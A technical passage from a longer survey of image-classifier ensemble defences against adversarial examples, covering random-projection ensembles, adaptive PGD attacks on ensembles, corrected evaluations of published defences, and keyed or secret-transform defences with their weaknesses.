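Carbone's thesis reprints the RP-Ensemble and RP-Regularizer results unchanged and gives more detail about the networks. It also compares random projections with Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many networks drawn from a probability distribution over the weights. Carbone and colleagues had proved that this averaging removes the gradient in directions off the data surface under strong assumptions, including infinitely wide networks, unlimited data, and a prior that favours no function over another. Under these assumptions, any network that fits the data and has a gradient off the surface is matched by an equally probable network with the opposite gradient, so the two cancel. According to Carbone, the random-projection methods improve robustness but are not known to be certifiably robust in a comparable limit.

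A weaker cancellation seems possible for RP-Ensemble, although the thesis does not derive it. Suppose the images lie in a flat subspace. Each member's training depends on how $R_j$ acts within that subspace, but not in perpendicular directions, where its entries are independent and average zero. At a point on the subspace, the perpendicular part of the member's gradient with respect to the pixels therefore averages zero over random draws. When $p$ members contribute equally, these parts point in unrelated directions, and the length of their average falls roughly as $1/\sqrt p$. Fifteen members would reduce it by a factor of nearly four.

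This argument supports using many projections, but it is far from a certificate of robustness. It covers only very small perturbations, real images do not lie in a flat subspace, and the gradient along the data surface does not cancel. The unprojected baseline also keeps its off-surface gradient, reduced only by its share of the vote. Averaging alone is not enough either, since an ensemble of 100 ordinary networks in the same thesis was no more robust than one.

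The thesis repeats the claim that the methods are comparable to state-of-the-art adversarially trained models. That claim is based on an MNIST comparison with networks trained on stored examples. On CIFAR-10, even those networks did far better than either method. Carbone planned to compare the methods with other defences that do not depend on a particular attack, and to reduce the computation RP-Regularizer needs. The code is public, but no one seems to have published an independent replication of RP-Ensemble.

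## Ensembles under attacks that use every member's gradient

Carbone and colleagues attacked only the baseline network, but an attacker who has RP-Ensemble's weights and projection matrices could attack the whole ensemble. Its output is a differentiable function of the pixels, so PGD can follow the gradient to look for a change that moves many votes at once. No published work appears to report such an attack on RP-Ensemble, but researchers have attacked many other ensembles this way, and most of those lost nearly all their accuracy.

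### The ensemble as one network

The ensemble can be written as one large network whose first layer stacks the $p$ projection matrices and a $d\times d$ identity matrix for the baseline, giving $pk+d$ rows. This layer's weights stay fixed during training, and the layers above it form $p+1$ separate blocks whose outputs are combined only in the final sum. With fifteen 64-dimensional projections of MNIST digits, the first layer turns 784 pixels into 1,744 values. Like the projections in the Melbourne network, it does not block gradients.

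Let $s_j$ be the gradient of member $j$'s own loss with respect to its $k$ inputs, and $s_g$ the gradient of the baseline's loss with respect to the pixels. The usual loss for the whole ensemble is minus the logarithm of the average probability that the voters give the correct class $y$. By the chain rule, its gradient is

$$\nabla_xL=\sum_{j=1}^{p}w_jR_j^{\top}s_j+w_gs_g,\qquad w_j=\frac{p_j(y\mid R_jx)}{\sum_{i=1}^{p}p_i(y\mid R_ix)+p_g(y\mid x)},$$

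with $w_g$ defined in the same way for the baseline. A member that already mislabels the image gives the correct class little probability, so it has little weight. The attack therefore concentrates on the voters it has not yet fooled.

One PGD step goes as follows.

1. Multiply the current image by each matrix and run all $p+1$ networks.
2. Run each network backwards to get its gradient, which has $k$ entries for a member and $d$ for the baseline.
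3. Multiply each $s_j$ by $R_j^{\top}$, which spreads it over the pixels, and add up the weighted gradients.
4. Apply the usual PGD update to this sum, keeping the result within the budget and the valid range of pixel values.

An attack step against an ensemble using fifteen of the smallest MNIST projections takes a little over twice the convolutional computation of the same step against the baseline alone.

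A common shortcut is to average the voters' losses with equal weights, but this can reverse the direction in which the attack changes a pixel. For example, suppose two of three voters still assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the correct class, and their losses have derivatives of +0.3 and −0.1 with respect to the pixel. The third assigns the correct class only 0.02 and has a derivative of −2.0. Weighting each derivative by the voter's share of the total correct-class probability gives about +0.09, so the attack brightens the pixel. The equal average is −0.6, so the shortcut darkens it. This makes the third voter even more wrong but pushes the first back towards the right answer. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) recommends attacking the loss of the averaged prediction instead, because averaging the losses gives a weaker attack when the loss is convex.

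The weighted gradient can still fail when every member is very confident. A member's loss gradient shrinks towards zero as its probability for the correct class approaches 1. Once the score, or logit, for that class exceeds the others by about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability to exactly 1. Logits don't saturate this way, so attackers often prefer a loss computed directly from them.

### Independent mistakes and an attacker who searches

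The usual case for voting assumes that members make mistakes independently. Suppose $p$ members vote by majority and each mislabels a given image with probability $q<1/2$. If their mistakes are independent, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a wrong majority by

$$e^{-2p(1/2-q)^2}.$$

For $q=0.3$ the bound is 30% with 15 members and 0.03% with 101. The exact chance with 15 members is 5%, so even a moderately sized ensemble of mediocre members does well on an image chosen without regard to the ensemble.

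A white-box attacker chooses the image after seeing the members. On MNIST, moving each of the 784 pixels up or down by the full budget gives $2^{784}$ possible perturbations, or about $10^{236}$. Suppose only one in $10^{29}$ of them fools any given member, and that a perturbation picked at random fools each of the 15 members independently. Then a fraction $10^{-232}$ of the perturbations fools any particular eight members, and there are 6,435 ways to choose the eight. More than 60 million perturbations would therefore fool a majority. Random guessing would never find one, but the attacker can use the gradient of the whole ensemble to search for them.

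Model diversity is more useful when the attacker must compute the attack before the defender chooses which model to use next. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies collections of models that fit the same data about equally well. When an attack defeats the deployed model, its owner can switch to another from the collection, which the attack may not fool. Hsu and colleagues call this reactive robustness. It depends on the attacker having worked on only one model, whereas a white-box attack on a voting ensemble uses all of them. They also cite Yao and colleagues (2025), who showed that adversarial examples computed on a diverse group of models transfer better to other models, so diversity can help an attacker too.

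Averaging does weaken a white-box attack to the extent that the members' gradients point in different directions. If $p$ gradients have the same length and the average cosine between pairs is $\rho$, the length of their average, relative to one gradient, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(p-1)\rho}{p}}.$$

With 15 members this is 26% for $\rho=0$ and 73% for $\rho=0.5$. For $\rho=0.5$, adding more members cannot bring it below 71%.

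Random projections might reduce $\rho$, but they also lengthen each member's gradient in pixel space by a factor of about $\sqrt{d/k}$. A rough calculation, not a published result, compares the two effects. It leaves out the baseline's vote and assumes that each projected member is as steep in its own space as an ordinary network is in pixel space. It also assumes that projection works perfectly, so that the members' pixel gradients are unrelated. The average gradient of fifteen 64-dimensional members is then 90% as long as the gradient of one ordinary network. Fifteen ordinary networks would have a longer average gradient than that only if the average cosine between their gradients exceeded 0.80. For 400-dimensional projections, the average gradient is 36% as long and the cosine threshold is 0.07.

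So larger projections may well do better against this attack, although smaller ones did better against transferred FGSM and PGD examples. Measuring the cosines in trained ensembles would show how far the calculation applies, and would take only one backward pass through each network per image.

### What an infinite ensemble becomes

If the members are linear classifiers, averaging their scores gives another linear classifier, so the attacker faces a single linear classifier however many members there are. A member with projection $R_j$ and weights $w_j$ gives an image $x$ the score $w_j\cdot R_jx$, which equals $(R_j^{\top}w_j)\cdot x$. The average of these scores is the dot product of $x$ with the average of the vectors $R_j^{\top}w_j$.

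Take a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearer mean. In pixel space its weights are $v$, the difference between the two class means, and in a projected space they are $R_jv$. The ensemble's weight vector is therefore the average of $R_j^{\top}R_jv$. Its expected value is $v$, but each member adds random components, and for Gaussian matrices the expected squared length of the average is

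$$\Big(1+\frac{d+1}{pk}\Big)\|v\|_2^2 .$$

With $d=784$ and $k=64$, the typical length is 3.6 times that of $v$ for one member and 1.35 times for fifteen, and it approaches the length of $v$ as the ensemble grows. The ensemble's average score for an image stays the same, so the $L_2$ perturbation needed to reach the decision boundary rises from roughly 27% of what the unprojected classifier requires with one member to 74% with fifteen, and approaches 100% as more are added. Averaging therefore recovers the robustness lost to projection by bringing the ensemble closer to the unprojected classifier.

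Robert Durrant and Ata Kabán analysed a more interesting case in 2015. Fisher's linear discriminant also takes account of how pixels vary together, by multiplying $v$ by the inverse of the estimated covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$. With fewer training images than pixels, $\hat\Sigma$ has no inverse, but its projection into a small enough space does. As the number of projections grows, the ensemble's weights approach

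$$\mathbb E_R\big[R^{\top}(R\hat\Sigma R^{\top})^{-1}R\big]\,v .$$

The expectation replaces the missing inverse. It has the same eigenvectors as $\hat\Sigma$ but limits the weight given to directions in which the training images hardly vary. An infinite ensemble of projected discriminants is therefore a single regularised discriminant. This can improve accuracy considerably when data are scarce. It may also improve robustness, but any such gain would come from the regularisation, which a designer could apply without projections.

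Neural networks have no such formula, but their average over every possible projection would still be a fixed function of the pixels, and an attacker can estimate its gradient from a sample of members.

In 2010, Battista Biggio, Giorgio Fumera and Fabio Roli argued for using ensembles in problems such as spam filtering. A linear filter that relies heavily on a few words is easy to evade by changing those words. Classifiers trained on random subsets of the features have to use whatever features they receive, so averaging them tends to spread the weight more evenly, which forces a spammer to change more of the message.

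Spreading weight evenly across features helps against an attacker who can change only a few features, but it can hurt against one who changes every feature slightly. Compare two weight vectors of Euclidean length 1, one with four weights of 0.5 and the other with 784 weights of 1/28. Changing four features by 1 each can move the first classifier's score by up to 2, but the second's by only 0.14. An $L_\infty$ attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.1 can move the first score by 0.2 and the second by 2.8. Biggio and colleagues' argument therefore doesn't apply to the small changes across all pixels that most image attacks use.

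### Ordinary ensembles and a faulty attack

The simplest ensemble averages networks that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Carbone tested one with 100 members on MNIST. It classified 99.4% of clean digits correctly, compared with 97.69% for a single network, but it was no more robust to attack. Its accuracy was 20.6% under FGSM, compared with 21.19% for the single network, and 0.3% under PGD, compared with 1.45%.

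In the same comparison, a Bayesian network kept 89.8% accuracy under PGD. This suggested that averaging can work if the members come from the right distribution. Feng and colleagues examined the public code from this line of research, corrected several errors and repeated the MNIST attacks. The table gives the percentage accuracy for networks drawn by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method, and by variational inference, a faster approximation.

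| Networks drawn by | FGSM, reported | FGSM, corrected | PGD, reported | PGD, corrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 96.0 | 11.62 | 97.0 | 2.19 |
| Variational inference | 93.6 | 51.45 | 93.8 | 0.07 |

One error was to average the members' gradients instead of differentiating the averaged prediction. Very large logits also caused numerical overflow, which set the gradient to zero for many images. The attack also applied the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, to outputs that were already probabilities. With ten classes, a second softmax reduces a probability of 100% to 23%, which distorts the loss that the attack is meant to increase.

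In Carbone's thesis, changing every pixel by 0.1 in a random direction reduced the Monte Carlo networks' accuracy to 85.0%, while FGSM and PGD with the same limit per pixel left it at 96.0% and 97.0%. The gradient attacks did less damage than random noise, so they had failed to find a useful direction. Carbone took this as evidence that the networks' gradients cancel, as Carbone and colleagues had proved for the ideal case. Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theorem, but their corrected attacks show that it does not protect networks of practical size.

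Some of these errors would be easy to repeat with RP-Ensemble. It outputs a sum of probabilities, while many standard attack losses expect logits. An evaluator who passed the output to such a loss without converting it would apply softmax a second time, and could then mistake a weak defence for a robust one.

### Ensembles of altered inputs

Feature squeezing resembles projection more closely, because it compares a classifier's outputs on several altered versions of the input. One version has fewer colour levels, and another replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. The defence rejects an image if the outputs differ too much. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) attacked each alteration separately and then the combination, using 100 randomly chosen test images and excluding any that the classifier already got wrong.

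On MNIST, reducing each pixel to black or white raised the average $L_2$ perturbation from 1.38 to 3.86, but the attack still succeeded on every image. A 3 × 3 median filter lowered the average slightly, from 1.38 to 1.29. On CIFAR-10, colour reduction raised it from 0.214 to 0.945, while median filtering again had almost no effect. He and colleagues found that the combined detector was not much stronger than colour reduction alone. They also found that fooling all three of a set of detectors designed separately by other researchers took only slightly more distortion than fooling the strongest one.

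They also found that examples designed to evade one defence often evaded others, which could explain why the protection from each defence did not add up when they were combined. Feature squeezing uses the same trained network for every version of the image, so its outputs have more in common than those of RP-Ensemble. However, *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) reports adaptive attacks on an ensemble defence built on transformed inputs, and concludes that this defence was also less robust than expected.

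### Ensembles trained to disagree

Networks trained separately on the same task may have similar weaknesses, so several defences train an ensemble's members to differ. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences, including three ensemble defences on CIFAR-10.

The first, by Pang and colleagues, adds a term to the training loss that rewards members for spreading their remaining probability differently over the wrong classes. Pang and colleagues reported 48.4% accuracy at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.01, but their attacks stopped after only ten steps, too early to show that the ensemble was not robust. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%. Running 50 steps reduced it to 20%, 250 steps to 10%, and three restarts to 7%. An attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moves along the decision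 boundary towards the original reduced accuracy to 5%, and to 0% after a few repetitions.

The second defence uses a random code to divide the ten classes into two groups for each member, which predicts the group an image belongs to. The ensemble then chooses the class whose code best matches the members' predictions. Its designers reported 57% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5. The second figure should have raised suspicion, because an attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The implementation passed each member's output through a chain of exponentials and logarithms that made the gradient numerically unstable. Removing the unnecessary steps and changing the loss brought accuracy at 0.031 below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes, with five restarts each, brought it below 5%.

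The third defence, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among three networks that store their weights and internal values at different numerical precisions. Its designers reported 13.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to 1.5% at 0.031, less than a third of that budget, by running 100 PGD steps on the average of the three networks' probabilities. The attack worked even though this loss doesn't match the majority vote, which an attacker can win by fooling two networks and ignoring the third.

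A mismatch can matter much more in other cases. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) examines a defence that picks one of two networks at random for each input. The earlier attack had averaged the networks' logits. The paper reports that an attack that averaged their probabilities instead cut accuracy from 60.72% to 37.37%.

Training members to have different gradients can also hide the ensemble's weaknesses from PGD. If two members' gradients point in opposite directions, their sum may be small or point in an unhelpful direction even when a nearby input would fool the ensemble. Yu, Gao and Xu designed an attack for this problem in *MORA* (2022). At each step, it estimates how strongly each member's output affects the ensemble's decision and weights that member's gradient accordingly. They tested ensembles that add probabilities, add logits or take a majority vote. Under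 this attack, most of the defences had accuracy at or near 0% on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.02 and on the hundred-class CIFAR-100 with a budget of 0.01.

Yu and colleagues also found that when an ensemble adds its members' logits, an attack can succeed while most members still give the correct answer. A few members with extreme logits outweigh the rest. Adding probabilities, as RP-Ensemble does, reduces this risk because no member can contribute more than 1 to any class.

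Error-correcting codes may still have some value. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) improved the architecture of the code-based ensembles and found them more robust than ordinary ensembles under adaptive attacks. Adding a form of adversarial training designed for the codes increased robustness further. These results are a reason not to dismiss every ensemble in advance, but RP-Ensemble lacks this sort of evaluation.

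### The multi-resolution ensemble

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) proposed a defence that seemed to avoid many of these failures. The defence feeds a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, and attaches a small classifier to each of many internal layers. A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' scores so that no single overconfident layer can decide the result. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from all of that class's scores, and ranks the classes by a middling score, the third-highest in the released code.

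One unusual piece of evidence in its favour was that an attack of unlimited size, starting from a blank image and aiming at "cat", produced visible cat-like features. Adversarially trained networks often have this property, and the result suggested that attacks could follow the gradient.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the released version and attacked it at 8/255. The table gives percentage accuracy on 100 test images. Each of the three rows after plain PGD adds a change to the attack in the row above.

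| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Computed with a plain average, then tried on the real defence | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Gradient averaged over several random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps and draws, and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Worse result of two attacks for each image | 10.9 | 13.6 |

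Removing CrossMax while computing the attack gave the largest single improvement in the attack on CIFAR-10. CrossMax makes the result for each class depend on whichever layer holds a particular rank, so a small change to the image can switch the gradient to a different layer. A plain average has a smoother gradient, and adversarial examples computed with it transferred well to CrossMax. Averaging over random draws dealt with the noise. RP-Ensemble already uses a plain sum and fixed matrices, so its gradient should be easier for an attacker to follow.

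The first version of this re-evaluation also had an error, which led it to report accuracy near zero. Fort (2025) explained in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack ran up to 20 stages and measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so a perturbation could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged and corrected the mistake, and the table uses the corrected figures.

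Fort also reported a preliminary result of more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, under a correctly limited attack, for a stronger version of the defence that uses all 54 layers of the network. Some of the remaining successful attacks may have changed what people see. When Fort showed two of the altered images to a lecture audience with a short list of possible labels, most people chose the same wrong label as the model. Two images are very little evidence, but Bartoldson and colleagues found the same effect on a larger scale in a study with human volunteers. Even so, 11% on CIFAR-10 is far below what adversarial training achieves at the same budget.

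### An ensemble with a certificate

*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) combines an ensemble with a form of proof. Each member is trained on images with a different amount of Gaussian noise, using soft labels from a teacher network that show how similar the classes are. Noise is also added when classifying an image, partly to obscure the gradient. One of the two voting rules gives more weight to members that did well on noisy validation images. The other picks the set of probabilities with the smallest total distance to the members' outputs, so that a few extreme members have little influence.

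The added noise alone is a weak obstacle, since an attacker can average the gradient over many draws of it, as Zhang and colleagues did. The certificate comes from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and checks how often they receive the same label. If they do so often enough, no perturbation below a calculated $L_2$ length can change the smoothed prediction, whatever the attacker knows. The guarantee is subject to a small chance of sampling error. Sadig and colleagues report higher certified accuracy on average than earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

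The ensemble helps here by classifying noisy images correctly more often. RP-Ensemble could serve as the base classifier in the same smoothing procedure, which needs only the classifier's outputs. Whether the resulting certificates would be useful depends on how accurate its members are on noisy images, which nobody seems to have measured.

### The missing test of RP-Ensemble

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and always need tuning to the defence. But they found that existing techniques could break all thirteen defences they examined, and Zhang and colleagues reported the same in 2024 for the defences they examined. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) turns this work into a benchmark for AI agents, which write attacks on published image defences and are scored on how far accuracy falls. RP-Ensemble has public code and few components, so attacking it would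 be a fairly easy task of this kind for a person or an agent.

The attack should follow the actual voting rule. Let $S_c(x)$ be the total probability that all the voters give to class $c$. A suitable quantity to increase is

$$m(x)=\max_{t\ne y}\log S_t(x)-\log S_y(x),$$

which is positive exactly when the ensemble mislabels the image. The attacker should calculate the logarithms directly from the logits, to avoid rounding. This loss remains useful when every voter is certain of the correct class. The gradient of $\log S_y$ is then close to zero, but the gradient of $\log S_t$ still shows how to raise the logit of the wrong class $t$ relative to that of $y$, with most weight on the members that already give $t$ the most probability.

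A reasonable first run would use 1,000 test images, 100 PGD steps, each of the nine wrong classes as a target and five restarts per target. For a sixteen-voter ensemble this means 72 million passes through a network, about as many as training one network on MNIST for 1,200 epochs, which is feasible with networks this small. If accuracy is still falling after 100 steps, the attack needs more steps. A second run should compute examples from the average of the members' logits and test them on the real voting rule, since attacking a loss that is easier to optimise can find examples that attacking the exact loss misses. MORA would be a sensible third attack, in case the members' gradients cancel.

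Several checks would show whether the attack works:

- PGD should do more damage than FGSM, and both should do more than random noise of the same size.
- Accuracy should fall to chance or below as the budget approaches 0.5.
- A query attack such as Square Attack should find few examples that PGD missed.
- A separate program should reload the saved images, measure each perturbation from the original and run the unmodified ensemble.

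The last check would have revealed the error in the first attack on the multi-resolution defence. For the final score, an image should count as correct only if the ensemble labels it correctly under every attack.

The most important comparison is with a plain ensemble of the same number of networks, trained on unprojected images from different random initialisations. It should have the same clean accuracy as RP-Ensemble, which probably means using smaller networks, because otherwise a difference in robust accuracy could reflect a difference in clean accuracy. Both ensembles should include the original baseline. It would also help to test the projected members without the baseline. Another ensemble, trained on images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels by ordinary resizing, would separate the effect of random projection from that of having fewer inputs.

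The budgets should be 0.3 on MNIST, to match the original experiments, and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The tests should also include several smaller budgets, in case every model scores zero at these. Training five ensembles of each kind, each with new matrices or starting weights, would give an idea of how much the scores vary by chance. With 1,000 images, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of up to 1.6 percentage points for each score.

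If RP-Ensemble kept a clear lead over the plain ensemble under these attacks, that would be good evidence that random projection adds real robustness. Results for other ensembles make such a lead unlikely at the standard perturbation budgets, where the accuracy of both would probably fall close to zero. A lead is more plausible at smaller budgets, especially with the 20 × 20 projections, which lengthen each member's gradient least.

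## Ensembles whose projections are kept secret

An attacker needs the projection matrices to compute an ensemble's gradient, so a defender can hide them. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, treated a hidden transform as a cryptographic key. They relied on Kerckhoffs's principle, which requires a system to stay secure even if everything except the key is public. Their attacker has grey-box knowledge but lacks the key, which the defender uses in both training and prediction.

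The argument works if the key stays secret, nobody can infer it or find a working replacement, and attacks computed without the key fail on the keyed network. Most published tests examine only the last condition, and they use fairly weak attacks.

The analogy with cryptography is also weaker than it looks. A good cipher has too many keys to search, and a nearly correct key reveals nothing. Keyed classifiers easily have enough keys, since the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit can be rearranged in about $10^{1930}$ ways. But an attacker who only wants a misclassification doesn't need the key, because any perturbation that fools the keyed network is enough, however the attacker found it.

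With a fully connected network, secretly rearranging the pixels adds no protection. The starting weights are random in the same way for every pixel, so rearranging the inputs only changes which weight belongs to which pixel. Training on rearranged digits therefore produces the same range of networks, as functions of the original pixels, as training on ordinary digits. The attacker faces the equivalent of an ordinary network trained from new starting weights, and adversarial examples made on one such network often transfer to another. A convolutional network depends on the order of the pixels, so a secret rearrangement changes what it learns.

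### Key-based diversified aggregation

A single secret permutation lowered accuracy on clean images. To recover it, Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues, in *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (2019), ran several keyed channels side by side and added up their outputs. They later called the method key-based diversified aggregation. Each channel processes an image in four steps:

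1. Apply a fixed linear transform $W$, for example the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies.
2. Apply an operation $P$ that depends on the channel's own key.
3. Convert the result back to pixels with $W^{-1}$.
4. Classify it with a network trained on images that went through the same three steps.

With $c$ numbering the channels, the predicted label is

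$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\sum_c p_c\big(y\mid W^{-1}P_cWx\big).$$

This is RP-Ensemble's voting rule without the baseline's vote. Taran and colleagues list the Melbourne experiment among earlier keyed defences. The general design allows $W$ to be a random projection, but they tested three other transforms. One omitted $W$ and rearranged the pixels. Another divided the DCT coefficients into four equal bands and flipped the signs of a secret selection of coefficients in one of the three higher-frequency bands. The last set one of those three bands to zero.

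The researchers used the first 1,000 test images of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey images of clothing. The attacker trained an ordinary network and ran the $L_2$, $L_0$ and $L_\infty$ versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack on it. These attacks fooled the attacker's own network on almost every image, and the researchers then gave the altered images to the keyed system. The table gives error rates in per cent. On unaltered images, the ordinary network's error rate was 1% for MNIST and 21% for CIFAR-10.

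| Test images | 1 permutation | 25 permutations | 3 sign-flip channels | 15 sign-flip channels | 3 zeroed-band channels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, clean | 2.83 | 1.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| MNIST, $L_2$ attack | 8.85 | 3.51 | 6.28 | 4.73 | 7.59 |
| MNIST, $L_0$ attack | 13.87 | 4.40 | 19.30 | 17.42 | 21.30 |
| MNIST, $L_\infty$ attack | 11.67 | 3.69 | 2.81 | 2.06 | 3.03 |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 47.03 | 39.00 | 21.20 | 19.20 | 21.10 |
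| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ attack | 47.76 | 39.04 | 22.42 | 20.92 | 23.28 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_0$ attack | 48.39 | 39.76 | 25.72 | 23.28 | 27.08 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ attack | 47.41 | 39.21 | 22.80 | 20.92 | 23.27 |

Rearranging a photograph's pixels destroys its local structure, and even with 25 channels the error on clean CIFAR-10 images was 39%. Flipping signs within one band distorts the picture but keeps it recognisable, which explains why accuracy is much better. On Fashion-MNIST, fifteen sign-flip channels had an error of 7.4% on clean images and 8.5% to 9.9% under attack.

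The version in the last column had no secret. Its three bands were fixed, so anyone who knew the design could apply the same transforms. Its error under attack was still at most two percentage points higher than that of three channels with secret sign flips, so the key can't account for much of the resistance in this experiment.

A follow-up by the same group, *Machine learning through cryptographic glasses* (2020), included a control that most projection studies lack. The researchers trained a second undefended network from different starting weights and tested it on the transferred examples, which had little effect on it either. One likely reason is that the $L_2$ attack used a confidence margin of zero, which makes transfer less likely. The researchers also tried PGD, but its settings were probably too weak, since it did less damage than Carlini-Wagner even to the network it was attacking.

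The 2020 paper also tested an attacker who builds a complete multi-channel system with different keys, which is a much better test of secrecy. But that test used only the OnePixel attack, which searches for one, three or five pixels to change. The attack raised the error by no more than half a percentage point. The system also included a filter by then, introduced in *Robustification of deep net classifiers by key based diversified aggregation with pre-filtering* (2019). In the 2020 version, the filter compares each pixel with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood and replaces it if the difference is too large. This removes isolated altered pixels effectively, so the filter alone may explain the result.

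The filter complicates the direct query test in the same way. The OnePixel attack raised the error of two undefended CIFAR-10 networks, to about 60–80% for one and about 35–60% for the other, while the error of the defended versions stayed near its level on clean images.

An attacker who knows the sign-flip design can also bypass the keys. No channel changes the lowest-frequency band, so a perturbation that uses only those frequencies passes through every channel unaltered. Even when a perturbation is spread evenly over all frequencies, each channel flips the signs of only about an eighth of its coefficients. The obvious attack, which neither paper tests, is to train a similar system with other keys and run PGD on it using only low-frequency perturbations.

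### Encrypted vision transformers and leaked keys

Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024) applied the idea to vision transformers in *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*. These networks cut an image into square patches, write each patch as a list of numbers, and multiply the list by a matrix of learned weights. In this paper, a patch has 16 × 16 pixels in three colours, or 768 values. Each member's key is a permutation of those values, the same for every patch.

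The network computes $EPb$ for a patch $b$, where $P$ is the permutation matrix and $E$ is the learned matrix. The key hides only part of the first layer and, like the square matrices in the Melbourne experiment, doesn't limit what the network can learn.

Iijima and colleagues fine-tuned each ensemble member from the same public model and attacked the resulting models on CIFAR-10 using AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 8/255 and without giving the attacker the keys. The table gives percentage accuracy under the full AutoAttack suite and under two of its four attacks. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

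| Model | Clean | Auto-PGD | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary transformer | 99.03 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| One keyed transformer | 97.69 | 93.78 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Four keyed members, all voting | 98.27 | 98.24 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Four keyed members, three or four voting at random | 98.20 | 98.22 | 76.50 | 76.29 |

Auto-PGD had practically no effect on the ensemble of four, but Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 1.54% by querying it. Almost every image therefore has a perturbation within the budget that fools the ensemble. The keys kept the gradient attack from finding these perturbations but did not make them hard to find with queries.

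The random choice of voters caused the difference in the last row by making the answers to Square's queries noisy. With five members instead of four, accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 79.85%. On ImageNet at 4/255, random voting raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 7.37% to 66.33%. Because this protection comes from randomness at prediction time, it would need testing against an attacker who repeats each query and averages the answers. With four members there are only five possible groups of voters, so averaging would take few repetitions.

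The researchers then gave the attacker some of the keys and ran Auto-PGD again on the four-member ensemble with random voting:

| Keys known to the attacker | Accuracy (%) |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 98.22 |
| 1 | 95.65 |
| 2 | 27.86 |
| 4 | 0.26 |

They report no result for three keys. Accuracy fell by less than three points when one key leaked, so a perturbation that fools one member evidently has little effect on the others. This is decent evidence that transformers with different keys have different gradients, which is more than the transfer tests of key-based diversified aggregation showed.

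The collapse at two keys is roughly what we should expect from the voting rule. Two fooled members are a majority in half of the possible groups of three, and they tie with the other two when all four vote. If the fooled members are at least as confident as the members that are still right, accuracy should fall below 50% even if the perturbation has no effect on the other two.

So the ensemble tolerates a leak as long as most of the keys stay secret. But a server that classifies images needs all four keys at once, and an intruder who copies one will probably copy the rest. Storing the keys and members on separate machines would make this tolerance more useful.

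Iijima and colleagues conclude that their method is better than the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench at the time, because their 76.29% exceeds its 71.07%. But the RobustBench figure is for an attacker who knows the whole model, and against such an attacker the ensemble scores 0.26%.

### Fitting a substitute for the secret

The strongest evidence against secret transforms comes from *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (Rusu, Calian and colleagues, 2022), which proposed one. The defence trains a small neural network on each image to output the colour at each pixel position, then passes the activations of the network's middle layer to a classifier. The secret key is a 64-bit seed that fixes the small network's starting weights and the order in which it is trained on the pixels. In the paper's threat model, the attacker knows everything else, including the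 classifier's weights, but cannot query the finished system.

Guessing the key did not work. With the right key, the classifier was 93.08% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images. With 100,000 randomly chosen keys, its accuracy averaged about 30%, and the best key reached 57%.

Rusu and colleagues then tried transferred attacks at 8/255, and the results depended heavily on the source network. Examples computed on an ordinary network left 81.91% accuracy, and ten networks that used the same defence with other keys together only lowered it to 75.64%. But a single network adversarially trained with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 reduced accuracy to 39.20%. Testing only with the ordinary network would therefore have overstated accuracy under transferred attacks by a factor of two. The tests of RP-Ensemble and key-based diversified aggregation relied largely on ordinary networks as sources, and it would be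 easy to repeat them with examples from an adversarially trained network.

Their new attack, the parametric bypass approximation, replaces the secret transform with a trainable one. The attacker puts a new network $h_\psi$ in front of the classifier $f$, keeps the classifier's weights fixed, and trains only $h_\psi$ on ordinary labelled images:

$$\psi^*=\arg\min_\psi\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\big[L\big(f(h_\psi(x)),y\big)\big].$$

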